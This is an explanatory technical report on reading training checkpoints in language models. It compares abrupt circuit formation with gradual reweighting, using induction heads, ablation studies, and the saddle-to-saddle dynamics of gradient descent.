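# Abrupt circuit formation or gradual reweighting: how to read training checkpoints

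## Two ways to read a series of training checkpoints

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Researchers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can compare them to find out when an ability appeared and what changed inside the network as it did. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. In some series of checkpoints, a new mechanism seems to appear suddenly and replace an older one. In others, the network has several ways of computing an answer at once, and the balance between them shifts slowly.

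An imagined series of checkpoints fits both descriptions. A language model, a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, trains for 9,000 steps, and its makers save a checkpoint every 1,000. They test each checkpoint on prompts that mention someone called Anna Petrova and later end with the word "Anna". In the training text, the most common word after "Anna" is "Karenina". The model predicts "Karenina" up to step 4,000, but from step 5,000 on it predicts "Petrova", which it copies from earlier in the prompt.

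The abrupt-formation reading is that the copying circuit, the set of network parts that together copy from the prompt, formed in a short stretch of training somewhere between steps 4,000 and 5,000. On this reading, the model could not copy from the prompt before that stretch, and copying displaced the frequency rule once it could.

The gradual reweighting reading is that the model was already using both mechanisms for computing an answer by step 1,000, but the frequency rule had more influence on the output. Copying's influence grew a little with every thousand steps, matched the frequency rule's at about step 4,500, and kept growing. On this reading, the answers flipped within a single interval only because the test records the model's top choice and ignores how close the runner-up was.

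### Tokens, heads and circuits

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model scores every possible next token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The loss measures the model's prediction error, and it is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. In one training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Researchers can therefore measure training time in steps or in tokens. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses the Pythia models, an open family in which each model has 154 public checkpoints. The checkpoints are at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and at every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step processes 2.1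 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to the tokens available to it, then brings over a transformed version of the information at those with high weight. The MLP works on each position separately. Heads and MLPs all add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. A head in layer 2 can therefore build on the output of a head in layer 1. Induction heads, the best-known case of copying from a prompt, usually depend on an earlier head in this way.

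Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between a mechanism and a circuit. A mechanism is a way of computing the answer, whatever parts carry it out, while a circuit is the particular set of parts. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

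Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting some of the network's activity and observing how the output changes. A knock-out ablation removes one part and measures the loss of performance, while a keep-only ablation removes all comparable parts except one and measures the performance that remains. Tigges and colleagues apply keep-only ablation to whole circuits. In one of their tasks, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They overwrite the activity along every edge outside the circuit with activity from a run in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the circuit is faithful, meaning that it accounts for the behaviour by itself. They look for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance, and search only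 among circuits with up to 5% of the model's edges.

### The output as a sum of mechanisms

A simple formula makes the two readings comparable. Let $x$ be an input, $t$ the amount of training so far, and $z_t(x)$ the list of scores that the network gives to the possible next tokens. Then

$$z_t(x) \approx \sum_k a_k(t)\, m_k(x)$$

where $m_k(x)$ is the pattern of scores that mechanism $k$ contributes on input $x$, and $a_k(t)$ is that mechanism's influence at time $t$. To measure influence, researchers intervene: they disable the mechanism at a given checkpoint and record how far the output moves.

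The example has two mechanisms. If each unit of influence adds one point to the score of the word its mechanism favours, and no other word is a serious candidate, the probability of "Petrova" is $1/(1+e^{-(a_{\text{copy}}-a_{\text{freq}})})$, and "Petrova" becomes the top answer when $a_{\text{copy}}$ overtakes $a_{\text{freq}}$. In both cases below, we hold $a_{\text{freq}}$ at 3. Under abrupt formation, $a_{\text{copy}}$ stays at 0 until step 4,250 and climbs to 6 by step 4,750. Under gradual reweighting, it climbs from 0 to 6 at a constant rate over all 9,000 steps.

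| Checkpoint (step) | Top answer, both readings | Probability of "Petrova", abrupt formation | Probability of "Petrova", gradual reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Karenina | 5% | 9% |
| 3,000 | Karenina | 5% | 27% |
| 4,000 | Karenina | 5% | 42% |
| 5,000 | Petrova | 95% | 58% |
| 6,000 | Petrova | 95% | 73% |
| 9,000 | Petrova | 95% | 95% |

The top answers are identical, but the probabilities are very different. Although real cases are seldom this clear-cut, the example shows how little we can conclude just from whether each answer is right or wrong.

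The formula has a precedent in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), which studied networks that learned to continue sequences from a fixed set of random sources. In these sequences, each symbol depends only on the one before. The researchers wrote down four algorithms for the task, which differ in whether they use counts of single symbols or of pairs, and in whether they recall a source from training or estimate a new one from the prompt. At each checkpoint, the researchers solved for the weights on the four algorithms that best reproduced the network's predictions. The training loss fell smoothly while one algorithm overtook another in weight. Because these weights were fitted to outputs, they show only that the network behaves like a mixture of the algorithms. Interventions would be needed to show that it contains four mechanisms that someone could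 switch off one at a time.

The terms of the sum are mechanisms, and two mechanisms can run through the same piece of the network. This makes the sum looser than the one Barez and colleagues write out over pieces, in which the residual stream equals the input plus everything that each attention module and MLP has added to it, setting aside a rescaling step. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports such an overlap in small two-layer transformers that learned to label handwritten characters. One strategy took the label from a matching example in the prompt. The other used pairings of character and label stored in the weights, but could choose only among labels that the prompt contained. Both used the same heads in layer 2. Knocking out one of those heads would affect both terms at once, so the result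 would not measure the influence of either.

The formula also treats a half-built mechanism as a weaker version of the finished one, with the same $m_k(x)$ and a small $a_k(t)$. If the early version computes something else, no single number describes its growth.

### Four questions inside "abrupt or gradual"

With the sum in hand, the choice between the readings breaks up into questions that can have different answers in the same training run.

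This report usually measures how fast $a_k(t)$ changes by the transition width, the amount of training between 10% and 90% of the change. In the imagined series, the width is 400 steps on one reading and 7,200 on the other. A width is meaningful only relative to the length of the run, and different changes in the same run can have different widths. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked the emergence of two attention patterns in models with about a billion parameters. One was copying from the prompt, and the other was a tendency in many heads to attend to the marker at the start of the text. In the models trained on the DCLM corpus, one pattern emerged gradually and the other abruptly, at token counts that differed by a factor of 10 to 20.

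A mechanism is new if its influence $a_k(t)$ was zero before the rise, and was already present if $a_k(t)$ was small but not zero. The speed of the rise doesn't distinguish the two cases, because an existing mechanism can have little influence for most of a run and then gain it quickly, and a new one can grow slowly from nothing. The question is hard to answer because an experiment can't show that the earlier influence was exactly zero, only that it was below some bound.

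Determining whether the old and new strategies coexist requires measuring the influence of both at the same checkpoint. Singh and colleagues observed their two strategies side by side from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from one to the other. But coexistence is also compatible with a sudden arrival. In the table's abrupt case, the frequency rule keeps its influence of 3 to the end, so it still contributes at step 9,000 even though it no longer determines the top answer. A "displaced" strategy may therefore be either outweighed or gone, and accuracy does not distinguish the two.

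The last question is whether the behaviour, the algorithm or the individual heads changed. Tigges and colleagues found heads that performed a function at one point in training and performed it weakly or not at all later, while other heads took it up and the overall algorithm stayed the same. Someone tracking only one of those heads would see a loss even though the algorithm had not changed. Singh and colleagues saw nearly the reverse. The heads in layer 2 kept doing much the same work, but the network's strategy changed because the heads in layer 1 had begun to pass them different inputs. Barez and colleagues accordingly use "phase transition" for a qualitative shift at any level and do not assume that behaviour and internal structure change together or equally fast. "Phase change" has a narrower meaning in work on induction heads, where it refers to a short stretch of training in which the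 two do change together.

In the standard form of abrupt formation, the change is fast, the circuit is new and there is little overlap between mechanisms. In gradual reweighting, the change is slow and the mechanisms are already present, with a long overlap between them. These features can also occur in other combinations. For example, a circuit may form quickly and then slowly gain influence relative to an older one for most of the run, in which case each reading would correctly describe part of the series.

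### Stages and overlapping waves

Developmental psychology has an older version of the same dispute. Jean Piaget proposed that children's thinking passes through four stages in a fixed order: sensorimotor to about age 2, preoperational to 6 or 7, concrete operational to 11 or 12, and formal operational from then on. A child reasons in a similar way about many different problems within a stage, and moves to a different kind of reasoning in the next. In *Emerging Minds* (1996), Robert Siegler argued that most theories of cognitive development share this picture, and compared it to a staircase. The child thinks in one way for a long time (a tread), then shifts suddenly (a riser) to a higher way of thinking, which replaces the old one and also lasts a long time.

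Siegler's alternative was a set of overlapping waves. Time's *Learning Doesn't Work Like a Staircase* (2014) quotes him describing development as "a gradual ebbing and flowing of the frequencies of alternative ways of thinking". The evidence came from watching children closely. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* reports that five-year-olds working on small addition problems used eight strategies between them, and that every child used more than one. Siegler and Campbell noted that a child may switch strategies within a few minutes. The model also includes the discovery of new approaches, which Macmillan's textbook figure *The overlapping-waves model* shows alongside changes in the use of existing ones. Some changes still look stage-like. On Piaget's own test, infants near the end of their first year switch quite quickly from ignoring a hidden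 toy to reaching for it, though with shorter delays they succeed months earlier. According to Noba's *Cognitive Development in Childhood*, whether development is continuous "depends on how you look at it and how often you look."

The waves are a suggestive but loose model for networks. Siegler's methods typically follow a child trial by trial, as a grant summary on Grantome explains, and the height of a wave is the share of trials on which the child used that strategy. *A new visualization and conceptualization of categorical longitudinal development* draws the waves as the probability of using each of five strategies, so when one rises the others must fall. In a network, several mechanisms can contribute to the same output on the same input, and all of them can grow at once. Some also counteract the rest, such as the copy suppression heads described by Tigges and colleagues, which lower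 the probability of words that have already appeared. *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain* allows that several strategies may be in conflict in the brain at once, too. But a count of trials records only the strategy the child ended up using, which makes it closer to the model's top answer than to $a_k(t)$.

### Where the readings part

The most obvious dispute is over scoring. If a jump comes from counting only whether the model's top answer is correct, it should become a gradual rise once researchers record probabilities, as it does in the last column of the table. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises during training in the probability of the correct token, so scoring cannot explain every jump.

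The two readings also differ on the flat stretch before a jump. Gradual reweighting implies that the mechanism was already growing then, and a progress measure, a quantity that tracks a mechanism before it shows in behaviour, should detect that growth. A defender of abrupt formation can accept the growth and reply that unfinished parts are not yet a working circuit. Ablation offers another test. If researchers remove the supposed new mechanism at an early checkpoint, abrupt formation implies that the output will not change, while gradual reweighting implies a small but measurable change. The test depends on removing one mechanism while leaving the other intact, which is difficult when they share heads.

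Researchers who disagree about whether a change was gradual or abrupt may just be describing it at different levels. Barez and colleagues point to controlled experiments in which many heads acquired a function gradually but their combined effect was sharp, so one researcher could report a gradual change and another an abrupt one from the same run.

The spacing between checkpoints limits what anyone can learn from them. The abrupt change in the imagined series took 500 steps. From step 1,000 onward, Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, so a change that short could begin and end between two of them.

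## The case for abrupt formation: induction heads

The best evidence that a circuit can form quickly comes from the circuit that copies text from the prompt, as in the Anna Petrova example. Researchers understand what each attention head in this circuit does, can measure the circuit at every checkpoint, and have watched it form in dozens of models.

### How the circuit copies

In the sequence "Anna Petrova met Boris and Anna", where each word is one token, an induction head at the second "Anna" raises the score of "Petrova" as the next token. The induction head depends on a previous-token head, an attention head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous position.

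The weights that an attention head assigns come from comparing vectors. The current position supplies a query, every available position supplies a key, and a position gets a high weight if its key matches the query. Copying then takes three steps:

1. In layer 1, the previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 2 now holds the information that its own token is "Petrova" and that "Anna" came before it.
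2. In layer 2, the induction head at the second "Anna" forms a query for "Anna". Its keys come from what the previous-token head copied, so the query matches position 2, the token that "Anna" preceded.
3. The induction head brings over the identity of the token at position 2, which raises the score of "Petrova".

In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at "Petrova" could depend only on that token and its position, so a query for "Anna" would not match it.

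The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore tested heads on sequences of 25 random tokens repeated four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. A head counts as an induction head if it has a high prefix-matching score and also raises the logit of whatever token it attends to.

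This definition describes how a head behaves, so heads that work in different ways can meet it. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism, in which the first head finds the earlier "Anna" and passes on its position, and the second head looks one place further along. The description of the standard circuit is also only approximate. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the attention weights of the two heads with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference from removing the first head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

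### A sharp change in many models

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Many of the others had one to six layers, and some of these had no MLPs, which makes them easier to analyse.

To measure in-context learning, the team took the average loss on the 500th token of a text and subtracted the average loss on the 50th. The difference is negative if the extra context helps, and its size measures how much. In models with at least two layers, the size was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion and stayed there. This means that the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token went from less than 1.2 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th to about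 1.5 times as high.

Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The loss curve also had a visible bump there, where loss briefly fell faster. Everywhere else, the curve flattened steadily. The one-layer model showed none of these changes.

Changes in how the models predicted individual tokens suggest that they learned to copy. During this window, they became much better at completing the name "Dursley" in the opening of a Harry Potter book once it had appeared. They also became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying explains this new error, but a general improvement in language ability would not.

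The change looks more abrupt in the large models, where it took perhaps 1–2% of training. The small models changed at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in runs of about 10 billion. That range is a fifth of the run, although any one model may have changed faster. But the large models have only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, compared with 200 for each small model, so we know less precisely when they changed.

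Other causes could explain why these changes coincided. One is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment and is often raised over an initial warm-up period. In the small models, the warm-up ended at 1.5 billion tokens, within the range where the change occurred. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order, so an unusual passage could have affected all of them at once, though small models trained only on books went through the same change. Olsson and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, that the models may have been learning to pass information between layers in general, which enabled induction heads along with many other mechanisms.

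### Moving the transition

To go beyond coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In these "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at a position with the key at the position before:

$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k_{j-1}^h$$

Here $k_j^h$ is the key that head $h$ would normally compute at position $j$, $\alpha^h$ is a learned number, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 1, the head is ordinary. If it is 0.5, half of the key at "Petrova" comes from "Anna", so a query for "Anna" can match that key without using an earlier layer.

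If induction heads drive the jump in in-context learning, smearing the keys should let a one-layer model go through the jump too and might make a two-layer model do so earlier than usual, and experiments found both effects.

This is stronger evidence than the coincidence because it rules out several other possible causes. The smeared-key models had the same training data and schedule as the ordinary models, so neither the warm-up nor an odd passage of text can explain why the transition moved. The jump also can't require learning to combine attention layers, since it occurs in a smeared-key model with only one layer. If induction heads were only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should have stayed at its original time, but Olsson and colleagues report that the improvement moved with the heads.

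However, the experiment covered only one-layer and two-layer models, and smearing gives every head easier access to the preceding token, which could also help other mechanisms. The team concludes that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. A bigger model might also use other mechanisms.

### Removing heads

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 knock-out ablations of single heads in the small models, at checkpoints throughout training. In the models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of the run. Ablation suits these models because their output scores are close to a plain sum of each head's contribution. In a model with MLPs, removing a head can also disrupt later computations that have little to do with the head's normal role.

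In the main ablations, the team recorded where every head attended in the intact model, then forced the same attention patterns on the ablated model. Removing a previous-token head therefore doesn't change where the induction head attends. The results measure what the induction head adds to the output, but they understate the importance of the previous-token head.

The cost of ablating every head grows faster than the size of the model, and the team had no ablations for its large models. It had examples instead. In the 40-layer model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching words when translating between English, French and German, which makes a broader role for induction heads plausible. Olsson and colleagues graded their overall evidence as follows:

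| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also cautions that a constant score does not imply a constant mechanism. After the jump, the in-context learning score stayed near 0.4 nats in almost every model, from two layers to 40. But the score is the difference between two losses, and one of them, the loss at the 50th token, keeps falling as training continues. Keeping the same gap from a better starting point is probably harder, and the model may need additional mechanisms to do it. A slow reweighting after the jump could therefore leave the score flat, so the case for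 induction heads is stronger for the moment of transition than for the end of training.

The case also depends on what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues measured the general benefit of a longer context. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2026) reports that other researchers have traced learning from a few worked examples in the prompt to a different set of heads.

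### What sets the timing and the slope

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether the transition could be predicted before training starts. They trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each, and added public Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. They fitted straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the point when induction heads emerged.

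Two settings predicted the date: batch size $B$, the number of text chunks per training step, and context size $C$, the number of tokens in each chunk. The number of training tokens at emergence was close to

$$N = T\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

with $T = e^{13.26}$, or about 570,000. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the formula puts the transition at about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and about 410 million for a batch of 512. Counted in training steps, the order reverses: roughly 2,800 steps for the small batch and 780 for the large one.

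The regularity strengthens the claim that the event is reproducible, which a single run per model could not establish. Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six of their configurations with three random seeds, and the timing of the event varied little.

The speed of the rise, however, depended partly on the data, so the same circuit can form more or less abruptly in the same architecture. When the team increased the share of text chunks containing a repeated pair of tokens, induction heads did not emerge significantly earlier or later, but the prefix-matching score then climbed more steeply. With smaller contexts, which contain fewer repetitions, the rise came later and was more gradual. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form.

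In another experiment, with 60 models, the team controlled repetition more precisely. Frequency was how often a token reappeared in the same text, and reliability was how often the same token followed it again. Reliability mattered more. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the next token was the same as before at least 30% of the time. When it was the same only 10% of the time, they never formed, however frequent the repeats were. This fits what induction heads do, since copying the token that came next last time helps only if it is likely to be right.

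Even very frequent and reliable repetition produced no induction heads, by the prefix-matching measure, in artificial text where each token was otherwise independent of the one before. There was some partial copying by other measures.

### When an older strategy comes first

None of this shows what happened to the models' earlier strategies, which are easier to follow in a simpler task. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to infer the probabilities from the sequence itself.

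One of their examples, with three possible symbols, runs 1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 2. There are at least three ways to predict what comes next:

- A uniform strategy gives each symbol a probability of one third.
- A unigram strategy counts single symbols. Nine of the 15 are 1s, so it gives 1 a probability of about 60%.
- A bigram strategy counts only what followed earlier 2s, which was 0 once and 1 once. With the right allowance for such a small sample, it gives 0 and 1 a probability of 40% each and 2 a probability of 20%.

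The bigram strategy is the best of the three, and an induction head can carry it out by attending to every symbol that followed an earlier 2.

At regular points in training, the researchers compared the model's predictions with those of each strategy. The predictions began close to uniform and soon moved to the unigram strategy. They stayed there through a long plateau, then switched rapidly to the bigram strategy. The attention weights changed at the same time. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second to the symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one.

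The earlier unigram strategy seems to have delayed the induction head. Edelman and colleagues trained some models only on chains in which all symbols are equally common in the long run, so that counting single symbols is useless. These models had no unigram plateau. When they added sequences for which the unigram strategy is ideal, the induction head formed later, even though the model still saw all the original sequences. The result held on average over ten random seeds.

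Comparing outputs can't show whether the older strategy then disappeared. There is some evidence that it did in a simplified version of the network that Edelman and colleagues analysed mathematically. In that version, the unigram and bigram strategies are two settings of the same weights. Training moved the second-layer weights close to the bigram setting, so little of the unigram strategy could remain.

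Language models have far more parts, and their older ways of predicting may well persist. When Olsson and colleagues removed heads other than induction heads, in-context learning usually increased. They suggest that the model can predict some tokens either from ordinary statistics or by copying, so damaging the first method leaves more for copying to contribute. This is their interpretation of a side result, but it suggests that both methods coexist after the jump, which the strict version of abrupt formation does not predict.

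### What existed before the jump

There is good evidence that models can learn to copy from the prompt quickly, and this has been seen repeatedly across models and datasets. That doesn't establish that no part of the circuit existed beforehand. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) examined this further claim in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a network simple enough to follow completely.

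In their task, the network sees $N$ pairs of an item and a label, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. The network has two attention layers and an output layer. It has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of each item's vector, which is more than 114,000 weights when $D = 64$. The team proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the value of $D$. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

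A network's position along these directions is a list of 19 numbers, which Muşat and colleagues call pseudo-parameters. In their experiments only three became large, and together they make up an induction head:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it, in layer 1.
- $\beta$ makes the repeated item attend to the label that followed its first appearance, in layer 2.
- $\gamma$ passes that label to the output.

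The loss dropped as these three grew. When the team held the other 16 at zero, training was almost the same but slightly faster, so the circuit could form without them.

With some further simplifications, Muşat and colleagues proved that $\gamma$ always passes a threshold of one half first, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$. The wait for $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the wait for the other two in proportion to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time until the circuit is complete.

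The order arises because both layers of an untrained network average over the tokens available to them. The correct label makes up about one part in $N$ of the average in layer 2, which is enough to train $\gamma$. The average in layer 1 contains a trace of each label's own item, which provides a weak signal for training $\beta$. Once $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have been learned, the gradient on $\alpha$ becomes strong, and $\alpha$ rises quickly.

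Edelman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their simplified network. At first only the second layer received a learning signal, and the first layer formed only once the second had begun to work. They suspect that this dependence at least partly causes the plateaus and sudden drops. It can't fully explain the abruptness, because the one-layer smeared-key models also went through a phase change. Experiments that hold parts of the circuit fixed during training test the idea more directly.

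In this small network, the parts of the circuit were already partly present before the jump. The first layer passed a faint version of the right signal before any training, and $\gamma$ grew well before the circuit was complete. Language models may be similar in one respect. The models that Olsson and colleagues studied already had a little in-context learning before the transition, and simple copying heads, which work without a previous-token head, occur even in one-layer models.

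The usual measurements would miss much of this early growth. A prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, so it doesn't capture $\gamma$, and while $\alpha$ is small, $\beta$ has little to match. In Muşat and colleagues' network, the score would probably barely change until $\alpha$ rose, when $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were already in place.

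## Why gradient descent can learn in steps

Gradient descent adjusts every weight a little at a time, yet induction heads formed in a short stretch of training after a long wait. Small adjustments can produce this pattern when training passes near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill, as at the top of a mountain pass. In plain gradient descent, each adjustment is proportional to the gradient, so training moves slowly near a saddle and speeds up as it leaves.

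Networks with two or more layers typically have a saddle where all the weights are zero, so a network with small starting weights begins training near it. The output depends on the layers multiplied together, so when two layers are both close to zero, a small change to either has almost no effect. Each layer therefore gets only a weak gradient until the other has grown.

### One mode

Suppose a network has one input $x$, two weights and no nonlinearity, so that its output is $w_2 w_1 x$. The correct output is $sx$, and $x^2$ averages 1. The loss is then $\tfrac12(s - w_1 w_2)^2$. If the training steps are very small, a limit that theorists call gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

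$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = w_2\,(s - w_1 w_2), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = w_1\,(s - w_1 w_2)$$

where $t$ is training time. Two weights that start equal stay equal, so we can write $w$ for both and $u = w^2$ for their product. Since $du/dt = 2w\,dw/dt$,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the target and $u$ is how much of it the network has learned so far. In the sum of mechanisms from earlier, $u$ plays the part of the influence $a_k(t)$. While $u$ is far below $s$, it grows exponentially, and as it approaches $s$ the growth stops. From a starting value $u_0$, the time at which $u$ reaches a fraction $p$ of its target is

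$$t_p = \frac{1}{2s}\left[\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The starting value appears only in the first term, so it delays every part of the curve equally. The wait grows with $\log(1/u_0)$, so a starting value a thousand times smaller adds about $3.5/s$ to it. The transition from 10% to 90% takes $\ln 9/s$, or about $2.2/s$, whatever the starting value.

A smaller starting value therefore makes the change look more abrupt only because the wait before it is longer, and the effect is modest. With $s = 2$, the transition takes up about a quarter of the time needed to reach 90% when $u_0 = 0.000001$, and about a seventh when $u_0$ is a million times smaller.

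The mode grows throughout the loss plateau. With $s = 2$ and $u_0 = 0.000001$, $u$ has increased almost 3,000-fold by $t = 2$, but only to 0.003. The loss has fallen only from 2.000 to 1.994, so its curve would look flat on a plot.

If $u_0$ were exactly zero, $du/dt$ would also be zero, and the network would never learn the mode. Any mode that the network learns must therefore have been present from the start, so a mechanism that seems new in this model must have started too small to notice.

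### Two modes and two pictures

A linear network with several inputs and outputs has several modes, each pairing a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs. A mode's strength $s$ measures how closely the two patterns are linked in the training data. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations of deep linear networks and found long plateaus followed by rapid transitions, as in simulations of nonlinear networks. In the simplest case, the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the weights start aligned with the modes. Each mode then follows the equation above independently of the others.

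The table shows when two modes with strengths 2 and 1, starting from the same $u_0$, each reach 10% and 90% of their targets.

| Starting value $u_0$ | Strong mode, 10% | Strong mode, 90% | Weak mode, 10% | Weak mode, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 3.08 | 4.18 | 5.81 | 8.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 1.87 | 1.20 | 3.40 |

With the smaller start, the strong mode is 90% learned at $t = 4.18$, before the weak mode reaches 10% at $t = 5.81$. The loss starts at 2.5, drops, and stays near 0.5 for a while before dropping again. Someone looking at checkpoints from this run would probably describe two stages.

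With the larger start, the weak mode reaches 10% at $t = 1.20$, when the strong mode is only 38% learned. The strong mode doesn't reach 90% until $t = 1.87$, so the same observer would now describe two overlapping waves.

The transition widths are the same in both rows, about 1.1 for the strong mode and 2.2 for the weak one. The rows differ only in the size of the starting weights, 0.001 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The boundary between the staircase and the waves is at a $u_0$ of about 0.0007, where the strong mode reaches 90% just as the weak one reaches 10%, and nothing special happens to the equation at that value. One smooth process can therefore produce both patterns, so seeing either in a series of checkpoints is weak evidence about what kind of process produced it.

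The gap between the strengths matters too. If both modes had a strength of 2, they would rise together from any shared starting value.

### From one saddle to the next

The loss plateaus near 0.5 because the network is close to a second saddle, where it has fully learned the strong mode but none of the weak mode. The gradient at the saddle is zero, but growing the weak mode would lower the loss. Researchers call movement through a series of saddles "saddle-to-saddle dynamics" and the resulting piece-by-piece learning "incremental learning".

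*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows why many kinds of network have these intermediate saddles. Suppose an attention layer with one head has reached the best solution that one head allows. If we add a second head with all its weights at zero, the output doesn't change and the new head gets no gradient. The larger network is therefore also at a point of zero gradient, which is usually a saddle if two heads can do better than one. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network that behaves like a smaller one can keep doing so. For example, two heads with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical under gradient flow.

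Their analysis gives two reasons why the pieces are learned at different times. In two-layer linear networks, the modes have different strengths, as in the worked example. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without softmax, the heads start at different values, and a head that starts ahead increases its lead. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation $dv/dt = v^2$. If one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the first reaches 1 at $t = 99$, when the second has only reached about 0.01, so the first head's lead has grown from twofold to about a hundredfold.

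The two causes respond differently to changes in the setup. When Zhang and colleagues made all the strengths equal, the later plateaus vanished in linear networks but only became shorter in linear attention. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because the largest of many random starting values tend to be closer together. Adding units to a linear network had little effect. So the size of the model, as well as the data, can affect how step-like a run looks.

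According to Zhang and colleagues, saddle-to-saddle dynamics require training to begin near a region where the network behaves like a smaller one, and to leave each saddle along a path that adds only a few effective units. Large random starting weights generally don't meet the first condition. As the team increased the scale of the starting weights, the plateaus gradually shortened, although networks at intermediate scales still learned simpler solutions first. But small weights are not strictly necessary, since linear networks that started with large weights confined to a few directions improved immediately and then went through plateaus.

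### Adding without replacing

In the worked example, the strong mode stays at full strength when the weak one is learned. Each step adds a mode to those already learned, so this theory explains why a change can be fast but not, by itself, why a new circuit would displace an old one. It therefore supports only part of the abrupt-formation reading. Edelman and colleagues' transformers seem to have done more than add a term when they moved from counting single symbols to counting pairs.

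Displacement can still occur in a closely related model. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied networks in which each input has its own coefficient, and each coefficient is the product of two weights. In one of their examples there are two coefficients, and training jumps through four points:

$$(0,\,0) \to (0.2,\,0) \to (0,\,1.6) \to (-0.2,\,2)$$

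The first coefficient becomes positive, returns to zero, and later becomes negative because the two inputs are correlated. While the second coefficient is zero, the first input partly substitutes for the second, so a positive value fits best. Once the second coefficient is active, this substitution no longer improves the fit. When mechanisms make overlapping predictions, learning a better one can remove an earlier one.

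### What is proved for linear networks

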